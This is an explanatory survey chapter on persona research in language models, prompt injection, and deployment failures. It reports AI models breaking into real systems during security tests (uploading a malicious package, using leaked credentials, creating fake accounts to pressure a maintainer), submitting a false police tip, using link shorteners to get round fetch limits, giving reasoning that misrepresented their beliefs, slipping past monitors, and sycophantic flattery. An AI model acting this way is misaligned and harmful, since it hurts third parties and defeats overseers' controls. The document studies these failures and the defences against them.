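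Nadaf tested whether such a representation is necessary. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same replies after a system prompt describing a reckless speaker and after one describing a cautious speaker. He derived a small set of directions from the differences between the hidden states, then removed those directions from the hidden states throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misaligned replies fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the intervention may have blocked more than the spread of misalignment.

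### A character or a matter of similarity?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, propose that bad behaviour spreads mostly to prompts that resemble the training data. This is a simpler explanation than the one the earlier findings suggest, that narrow training brings out a villainous character. They measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original model's hidden states. More distant prompts tended to get less harmful replies from the fine-tuned model, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

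That figure overstates how well distance predicts a single reply, because it comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer that gave the best result. For the three advice datasets, the closest prompts also tended to be the most open-ended, which may leave more room for a harmful reply. Still, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that hidden states from before fine-tuning could predict how aligned a model's answers would be afterwards.

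Li and colleagues then kept the content of the training data but changed its form. For example, they rewrote bad medical advice as a Python function that returned the same advice. On average, the code versions produced about half as much misalignment. They also calculated a misalignment direction for each fine-tuned model and compared the directions by cosine similarity, where 1 means that two directions are the same and 0 means they are unrelated.

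| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

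Removing the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model trained on medical advice increased its misalignment. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that all these models share a single evil character.

Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while those trained on wrong advice more often gave harmful recommendations. Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models on 13 datasets and found that models that misbehaved at similar overall rates could do so in very different ways. Narrow training may bring out several characters, or it may spread particular habits to similar prompts.

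### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as evil or sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced an automatic way to make one. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a description of the trait, which a language model turns into opposing system prompts, for example one for an evil assistant and one for a kind assistant. The researchers collect replies under both prompts and take the difference between the average hidden states for the two sets, as in the work on refusal directions described earlier.

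In two models with seven and eight billion weights, Chen and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved the hidden states along each trait's vector. This shift correlated with the trait's strength after training, with coefficients of 0.76 to 0.97. Shifts along one trait's vector also correlated with the strength of other traits, at 0.34 to 0.86, so only part of the predictive power was specific to the trait. They could also estimate the shift before training by comparing the training replies with the replies the model would have written itself.

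Strong steering against an unwanted trait can also reduce general ability. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) likewise describes a trade-off between the strength of a trait and the quality of the text. Chen and colleagues found that adding the unwanted vector during fine-tuning did less damage. The vector supplies the trait needed to fit the data, so training builds less of it into the weights, and the software stops adding the vector once training ends.

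*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the extraction method failed for some traits, although a vector taken from a related fine-tuned model could still produce them.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the direction that separates a model's usual character from the others it can play. They gave Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B system prompts for 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 replies for each role. They averaged the hidden states for each role, then calculated the Assistant Axis by subtracting the mean of all the roles from the average for the models' ordinary replies.

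When the researchers steered Qwen away from the Assistant, prompted it to act as a debugger and asked for its name, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Steering base models towards the Assistant end of the axis made them complete "My job is to" more often with the work of therapists and consultants. So the Assistant seems to draw on helpful human characters that the base model had already learned.

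Lu and colleagues then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the Assistant when discussing coding or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. Models that had drifted further were more likely to answer a harmful question, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52, so distance alone explains at most about a quarter of the variation. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful replies.

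To limit drift, the researchers corrected the hidden state h whenever its component along the axis v fell below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

If the component is 3 and the threshold is 5, the correction adds 2v to bring it back to 5. If the component is already above 5, nothing changes. Applying the correction to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no loss on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the best settings using those same kinds of test, so the result may be somewhat optimistic. Without the correction, these jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, so many would still work with it.

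### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) brings these findings together in a general theory. A base model learns to simulate many different people, fictional characters and machines because it has to predict what they would write. Post-training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished model behaves. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, credit the basic idea to earlier writers.

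According to this theory, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Suppose a malicious programmer is 20 times as likely as an honest one to add an unrequested security flaw. By Bayes' rule, one such example multiplies the odds that the Assistant is malicious by 20. The theory also explains the educational control. If the user asks for flawed code for a class, an honest programmer would supply it too, so the odds barely change.

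It also explains inoculation prompting, in which developers change the training prompts to ask explicitly for the bad behaviour. The model can then learn from the examples without becoming broadly misaligned. Anthropic notes that longer training sometimes weakened this protection.

The calculation is only an analogy. If each example favoured malice by 20 to 1, a handful would make malice almost certain, yet after 6,000 examples GPT-4o gave misaligned replies to only 6% of the longer set of questions. Marks and colleagues also think it goes too far to equate fine-tuning with updating probabilities.

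Other experiments fit the theory well. Models trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, saying, for example, that the United States has 38 states. A model trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German responded in German when told to act as Pangolin, even though its training included no examples of Pangolin's responses. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes could detect emotional content equally well in base models and their post-trained versions, which suggests that post-training builds on existing representations.

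Much of this evidence is easy to explain after the fact. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so if training on it had only made models careless, a supporter could have counted that as evidence for the theory too. Marks and colleagues attribute inhuman mistakes, such as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, to a model's limited ability to play its character. This explanation may be right, but it makes the theory harder to refute.

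Predictions about new training methods test the theory better. One is that adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training data should improve the Assistant's behaviour. In 2026, Tice and colleagues found that more descriptions of well-behaved AI in pretraining led to better behaviour after post-training, and that descriptions of harmful AI had the opposite effect. Another prediction is that training a model to claim it doesn't know its system prompt will make it more likely to lie in general, whereas training it to say it can't reveal the prompt will not.

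### Rival views

The theory may become less accurate as models are trained with more reinforcement learning. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts it as roughly true of current models but argues that it will fail for a superintelligent one. No text in the training data comes from such a system, so the Assistant would have to develop beyond any character the base model had learned. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming would shape that development, in a process very different from how people form their values. One reply to the essay objects that traits strengthened earlier in training would probably persist.

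*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a version of this change in which the same character remains but training slowly distorts its values. The evidence on whether post-training creates anything new is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Their impression, which is not based on measurement, is that the theory did not become less useful during 2025, when post-training expanded greatly.

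A second rival view is that the network has aims of its own and the Assistant is only a mask. Its supporters often picture the network as a shoggoth, an alien creature from horror fiction. The view at the other extreme is that the network is like an operating system, which runs the character but has no aims of its own. In between, a simple mechanism might switch between characters in a way that serves a goal none of them has.

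Marks and colleagues consider a model trained to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a liar, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case the system deceives the user although no character is lying, so a probe trained to detect lying characters might miss the deception.

In another experiment, the user's message describes a coin toss that will decide Claude Sonnet 4.5's task. If it lands heads, the model will solve a probability problem, and if tails, it will write a program for poisoning a city's water. When the model continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 variations, it generally favoured the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave both outcomes about equal probability. The network might have preferences of its own, or the Assistant's preferences might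 affect all the text the network writes.

Other researchers doubt that the Assistant is stable enough to explain much. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises an argument by the blogger nostalgebraist that developers never defined the character coherently, so models fill the gaps with conflicting patterns from their training data. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations in long coding sessions and found that some drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Lu and colleagues saw little drift in coding conversations of at most 15 turns.

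Anthropic's *Persona selection model* expresses confidence that its theory captures an important part of current behaviour, but less confidence that the theory is complete or will remain accurate.

### Observations that could decide between them

Researchers could test whether reinforcement learning creates new dispositions by comparing saved versions of one model from different stages of training. If training only selects a character, directions from the base model should explain a new behaviour, and reframing the training prompts should change that behaviour. If training builds something new, the features behind the behaviour should have no counterpart in the base model. In one comparison that Marks and colleagues cite, under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. If that share rose steadily with more reinforcement learning, it would be evidence for new dispositions.

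Evidence that a network has aims separate from the Assistant's would have to show a preference that the Assistant doesn't share. The coin experiment revealed only preferences that matched the Assistant's. Role-play would be a much less plausible explanation if a network steered towards the same outcome while playing many different characters, none of which had any reason to want it.

The objection about instability is easier to test. Researchers could measure a model's traits in short conversations and check how well those traits predict its behaviour hours into a task. Lu and colleagues found that the content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the Assistant Axis. If the latest message also predicted behaviour better than the model's usual traits did, the character would explain little of that behaviour.

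A useful experiment on emergent misalignment would separately vary what the training data implies about its writer and how closely it resembles the test questions. If the writer's implied character matters most, training on malicious code should affect the model's medical advice despite the difference in format, and harmless data should have no effect however closely it resembles the test questions. Domingues and colleagues point out that supporters of each explanation have so far used different models, data and training methods. Their benchmark, which measures eight kinds of misbehaviour with 3,202 test items, could make such results comparable.

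## Observations of models that use tools

A language model only produces tokens. It can check the weather, edit a file or fill in a web form because other software finds the tool calls in its output and carries them out.

### One tool call

Suppose a developer gives a model a single tool, which looks up the weather, and a user asks whether to take an umbrella in Oslo. The table shows what enters the context at each stage.

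| Stage | New text in the context | Source of the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A description of the tool: its name, `get_weather`, its purpose, and its one input, a city | The developer |
| 2 | The question about the umbrella | The user |
| 3 | A call to `get_weather` with the city set to "Oslo" | The model |
| 4 | The result: 6 °C, rain until 18:00 | The weather service |
| 5 | Advice to take an umbrella, because it will rain until six | The model |

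Because of post-training, the model is likely to generate the marker that opens a tool call when a tool would help. It generates this marker, the tool's name and the city one token at a time, so even the choice to use the tool is a next-token prediction. When the model generates the closing marker, the software pauses generation, sends the request to the weather service and adds the reply to the context between a separate pair of markers. The model then continues generating from the longer context.

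The result affects later predictions as any other tokens would. Without it, a model that had begun "Today's forecast for Oslo is" might give "rain" a probability of 0.3, based on training text about Norwegian weather. With the result in the context, the probability might be 0.98. If the software failed to pause generation at the closing marker, the model would probably write a plausible result itself, and later tokens would depend on that invented forecast.

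An agent is a model that repeats this loop, with each call depending on the results of earlier ones. Some agents make more than a thousand calls in one run.

Tools let a model use facts that its weights don't contain, such as today's weather or a birthday that appeared only once in its training data. However, mistakes in tool calls can be harder to catch or undo than mistakes in text. A wrong call may delete a file before anyone has read the call, and software usually can't take back a form that the model has submitted to someone else's website.

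### Instructions hidden in tool results

The text at stage 4 came from neither the developer nor the user. If the weather service's reply also recommended that everyone buy its premium forecast, the model might repeat this as its own advice. Placing instructions where a model will read them as data is called prompt injection. Attackers use it for more serious purposes, such as getting an agent to reveal private information.

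A model can mistake data in a tool result for instructions because both are tokens in one sequence, and only training has taught it to treat them differently. The difference is hard to learn because a tool result is supposed to change what the model does, and sometimes the model should even follow instructions in it. For example, a user may ask an agent to install a program by following its manual, which the agent receives as a tool result. Whether the model should obey a sentence in a result therefore depends on what the user wanted, and no marker in the sequence records that. Developers train models to rank tool results below the system prompt and the user's message, but models don't follow this ranking reliably.

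Developers measure how well an agent resists planted instructions by putting them in pages or files and counting how often it obeys. In August 2025, Anthropic tried 123 attacks on a version of Claude that operates a web browser, and 23.6% succeeded. After it added defences, including permissions for individual sites and classifiers that check for suspicious content, 11.2% succeeded. In November 2025, it reported a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with newer safeguards, on a different test in which the attacker adapted to the model, and still called this a meaningful risk. If an attacker had ten independent tries, the chance of at least one success would be about 70% at a success rate of 11.2% and almost 10% at a rate of 1%.

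These figures are older than the current models, and outside researchers can report much worse results. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, reports that a researcher got Anthropic's coding agent to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time, and that Anthropic said the behaviour was as designed. Willison (2026), apparently discussing the same case, accepted a reader's point that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed an instruction from the website. The attack worked by confusing the agent about its environment, so a model that ignored every hidden instruction could still be vulnerable.

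### Break-ins during security tests

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models. According to Fortune (2026), this led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a detailed analysis of the first three.

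All four happened in exercises where a model had to retrieve a secret piece of data from a fictional target. The prompts described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the model could attack. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, as is standard in such tests.

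The models misread the situation in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It acknowledged in its reasoning that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise, downloading user data and deleting records. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a full replica, and broke into unrelated accounts. It stopped once it recognised its mistake. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the record, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

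In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that test new packages, but one system leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet was a simulation. In July, Anthropic took such statements largely at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on the model's own account. This fits earlier evidence that written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reaches an answer.

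To test the account, the researchers showed each tool result from the incident to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be probable signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly identified only about 1% of them as real in its reasoning. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27% were real. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but the surrounding context changed its interpretation.

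The researchers then edited the record and let the model continue. Strengthening the signs of a real network just before the model committed to the PyPI plan raised the share of runs in which its reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. When they inserted a line stating outright that the server was on the public internet, the model never continued with the original upload, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it.

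A third experiment added a user message limiting the task to systems named in the prompt. The table shows how often the model stopped, by the number of turns it had taken since the reminder.

| Position of the reminder | Runs in which the model stopped |
| --- | --- |
| Last message in the context | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

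The reminder was still in the context in every row but the last, so its influence weakened as the model's own activity accumulated after it. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw it in the other two incidents it analysed closely. The effect resembles Sinha and colleagues' finding that errors in a model's history lead to more errors. Reruns of this kind start with the model's earlier harmful actions in the context, so they can't show how often a fresh run would reach the same point.

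Prompt injection succeeds when a model gives a tool result too much weight. In these incidents, a false statement in the prompt outweighed hundreds of accurate tool results. Training a model simply to trust tool results less would reduce prompt injection but could make the model more likely to disregard accurate results.

Mythos 5 also attacked real people in a similar exercise in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models internet access. AISI (2026) reports that, in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer didn't accept the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

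AISI later reproduced the exercise in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. They found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent case. They recommend that testers count harmful behaviour as evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a test, since a model could otherwise excuse almost anything it did in a simulation.

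### Unintended actions on ordinary websites

The break-ins happened when developers had asked a model to attack something. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases, many of them from tasks such as searching the web or collecting data. Claude models ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on their web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

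Most of the cases followed one pattern, which Anthropic calls persistence. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's definition, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given. Training that rewards finished tasks could encourage this, because a model that stops at an obstacle gets no reward, even if stopping was right. Anthropic is changing its training to make this behaviour less likely.

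In the best-known case, by contrast, the model had no obstacle to get round. Claude Haiku 4.5's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it filled in the police tip form and claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out forms. The website's records marked the tip as spam, and the police learned of it only in October, more than two months later, when Anthropic told them.

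Anthropic thinks clearer limits on targets and permitted actions might have prevented some of these failures, but points out that people give models ambiguous tasks every day. A list of forbidden actions can't anticipate everything a model might do on a random web page. A human tester with the same list would probably have seen that inventing a witness statement was wrong.

### What the cases show about frequency

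A single documented case proves that a model can behave in a certain way under certain conditions, and it gives researchers something specific to test for. In another set of case studies, Anthropic describes such reports as "concrete anchor points" from which developers can measure similar failures. Researchers can't calculate a failure rate from case reports unless they also count the runs in which nothing went wrong, and even then the rate depends on which runs they include.

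Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The three incidents involved six of those runs, or about one in 23,500, but this count doesn't show how many of the other runs had a similar misconfiguration. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a rate of nine in 43 runs (21%) for Mythos 5 in AISI's exercise, where internet access was always available. In a simulated exercise that Anthropic built with no solution inside the permitted limits, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

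All three figures are accurate, but they count different things. The first is an average over many runs that may have offered no opportunity for the behaviour. The last two come from settings that make harmful actions much more likely than in ordinary use, and Anthropic expects the behaviour to be rare when nobody has asked for a cyberattack.

Models also differ in how often they take unsanctioned or harmful actions. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI found unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs across several models. If these include Mythos 5's 43 runs, the other models account for only one case in 79 runs. In Anthropic's simulated tests, the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time. They did so only after correctly stating in their reasoning that the environment was simulated, so their rate on real systems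 could be lower.

Any count also depends on what the search can detect. Anthropic's first review missed the fourth incident because it didn't include the relevant records. The company then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had a Claude model review the 9.2 million that the scan selected. This found no further incidents of similar severity, but the method can miss incidents. When Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. METR is investigating the four incidents independently.

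Monitoring a model's wider use can give a rate for a behaviour, but a low rate may still mean many cases. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, lists attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses. In a billion responses, that would mean up to 100,000 attempts, not including any that the monitoring missed.

### Controls outside the model

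Software can enforce some limits whatever the model writes, and the simplest are limits on the form of a tool call. Anthropic's strict tool use guarantees that a call's inputs fit the developer's specification. As with constrained decoding of other output, the values can still be wrong, so a weather call might name Bergen when the user asked about Oslo. Since Claude Fable 5.1, developers also can no longer force a tool call with several models, so the format is guaranteed only if the model makes one.

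Permissions limit what a correctly written call can do. A developer can withhold a tool, restrict it to certain websites or require approval before an action. A person can approve every action in a booking, but Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in its PyPI run, and automatic checks are more practical at that scale. Anthropic tested its own checks on the three main incidents and found that Claude Fable 5's cyberattack classifiers would have blocked all three, while the classifiers that check actions in Claude Code would have blocked two. Spending limits pause an agent when it reaches a set cost. They don't detect harm, but they shorten a run that nobody is watching.

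Fetching a web page can leak private data because the request sends out the page's address. If a hidden instruction gets a model to add private data to an address on an attacker's website, the attacker receives the data as soon as the software requests the page. A rule that the model can fetch only addresses it didn't make up blocks this attack, however convincing the hidden instruction is (Willison, 2026).

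Since 7 October 2026, Anthropic's managed agents, which run on the company's own servers, have been able to open an address with the `web_fetch` tool only if it has already appeared in the session in a permitted source. User messages, search results and pages the tool fetched earlier count as permitted sources. An address that appears only in the model's own output, the system prompt, an attached document or the output of other tools is not allowed. If the model calls the tool with such an address, the tool returns an error and the model continues from there.

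When Anthropic introduced an earlier version of the rule in 2025, the permitted sources included the output of some other tools. Willison (2025) objected that attackers can often influence this output, and that developers commonly paste outside text into user messages. The October rule excludes the output of those tools but still permits text in user messages.

Links on fetched pages are another weakness. In July 2026, Willison described a loophole that Ayush Paul had found in the ordinary Claude chat service, which also let the model follow links on pages it had fetched. An attacker who writes the page controls those links and can learn information from which ones the model follows. The October rule still permits links from fetched pages, and Anthropic says only that the rule reduces the risk of leaks.

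A fixed list of permitted websites is stricter, because it limits where a request can go as well as where the address came from. Since October, if the developer has chosen limited networking, the list of sites an agent's cloud environment can reach has also applied to its search and fetch tools. An organisation's own website restrictions now apply too, including when one address redirects to another. Covering redirects matters because Claude models had already used link shorteners, which redirect, to get round limits on fetching.

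These controls have the same strength and weakness as decoding rules. They determine exactly which calls can run, regardless of how the model interprets its situation. But they can't distinguish a useful action from a harmful one that uses the same permitted tool. A rule that allowed Claude Haiku 4.5 to submit forms on the Philadelphia website would have allowed both real and invented tips.

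## Measurements and failures in deployed services

Greedy decoding should produce the same reply to the same prompt every time, but on a busy service it often doesn't. Computers store the numbers in a forward pass with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can change from one request to the next.

### Why greedy decoding can give different replies

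*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines published in September 2025, gives an extreme example of rounding. Adding 10²⁰ to 0.1 and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives zero, because the computer rounds away the 0.1 in the first step, but the result is 0.1 if the computer subtracts 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1.

Horace He and colleagues found that varying replies were not caused by a processor's cores finishing in an unpredictable order, which was a common explanation. When they multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor, every result was identical. An ordinary forward pass adds its numbers in a fixed order for a given set of requests.

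That order depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. In a large batch, each core can do whole sums by itself. In a small batch, some cores would have nothing to do, so the software may split one sum among several cores and combine the partial results. A user's reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service, although no information passes between their requests.

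The differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost tied. Many models calculate in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart. If one order of addition gives a logit of 20.05 and another gives 20.07, the first rounds to 20 and the second to 20.125. This can change which token has the highest logit, and every later prediction then uses a different context.

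Horace He and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, they began to differ on Feynman's birthplace, with 992 giving it as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

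They then rewrote the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the processor, so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size. For example, the usual attention kernel may divide 1,000 stored positions into four groups of 250, but use a different number of groups when the server is busier. The new kernel always uses groups of 256, with any remaining positions in a smaller group at the end. With the new kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical.

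The new kernels were slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel. Thinking Machines had put little effort into optimising the kernels. It published their code with a demonstration for vLLM, a widely used program for running models.

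Rounding can also disrupt reinforcement learning, because the software that generates replies and the software that updates the weights may calculate slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. In one of He and colleagues' experiments, the reward collapsed partway through training unless they corrected for this difference. When they made the two calculations identical, training ran smoothly without a correction.

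Reasoning models are especially sensitive to rounding because they write long replies. If rounding had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing each token, it would alter about 10% of replies with 1,000 tokens but 63% of those with 10,000. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, measured the effect under greedy decoding in bfloat16. Varying the batch size and the number and type of processors changed the accuracy of one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, by up to 9% and the length of its replies by up to 9,000 tokens. A small difference between two models' test scores may therefore come from the hardware.

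The paper's remedy is to store the weights in 16 bits but do all the calculations in 32. This makes rounding errors much smaller, so they change the top token less often. Fixing the order of addition instead gives exactly the same result every time, but only while the hardware and software don't change.

### Faulty token selection at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a more serious problem in which rounding also played a part. In August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Claude lowered the quality of its replies.

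| Fault | Main period | Models | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September | Sonnet 4 | Short requests went to servers set up for contexts of a million tokens |
| Wrong server settings | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | Unsuitable tokens sometimes got a high probability |
| Faulty search for the top tokens | Late August to 12 September | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | The software could drop the most probable token |

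The second fault could put a Thai greeting in the middle of an English reply or an obvious syntax error in a program. The third went back further, to December 2024, when engineers found that the most probable token sometimes disappeared at temperature zero. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit ones, so they could rank different tokens highest. The engineers added a workaround.

In August they rewrote the code to correct the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. The software used an approximate search for the most probable tokens to save time. The search was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable ones, but at certain batch sizes it returned completely wrong results. In the weather example from the first section, losing "grey" at the decoding step would raise "overcast" from 33% to 72% and double the chance of "purple" to 2%, even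 though the network's prediction was correct.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic at first couldn't distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month, after the complaints became more frequent. Its own tests had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

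The faults were hard to identify because they affected users unevenly. The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, but a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing raised this to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Their later messages were then likely to go there too, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing.

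Anthropic replaced the approximate search with an exact one, which was slightly less efficient. It also added tests for unexpected characters and planned to run quality tests continuously on the systems that customers use, where they can detect routing faults that tests on a separate copy of the model can't.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. This fault came from post-training, so it was in the model's weights.

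OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The reward formula from the section on safety training shows how a change of this kind can reverse a model's behaviour. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply one point above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering reply 1.5 points ahead, and β is 0.1. Training on the main signal alone would divide the odds of flattery by about 22,000. If both signals had half the weight, the flattering reply would score a quarter of a point higher, and training would multiply the odds of flattery by about 12. These figures are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real weights.

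Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead with the update. The user trial couldn't have settled whether the model was sycophantic, because it measured whether users liked the replies, and people often like flattery.

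OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and had recognised the problem from user feedback and its own monitoring by Sunday. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce it, then began restoring the earlier model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems, even when user trials look good.

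The change to the system prompt made it harder for outsiders to find the cause of the flattery. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the withdrawal, and looked for differences that could explain it. But OpenAI had changed both the prompt and the weights within two days, so a difference between the prompts could be part of the fix even if the original prompt hadn't caused the flattery.

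### Changes to Grok's system prompt

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, failed several times in 2025 because of text in its system prompt. On 14 May it began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that the fault lasted several hours.

xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, it said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that whoever made the change had got round the company's review process. xAI had given a similar explanation in February, according to The Decoder (2025). After the May incident it promised stricter reviews, a team to watch Grok's replies around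 the clock, and publication of the system prompts so that the public could comment on changes.

These measures didn't prevent a worse failure in July, when Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traces this to a weekend update that told Grok not to avoid claims that were "politically incorrect, as long as they are well substantiated". In xAI's slightly different account, summarised in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a software update late on Monday 7 July accidentally restored old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. The Decoder reports that these instructions also led Grok to copy the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones.

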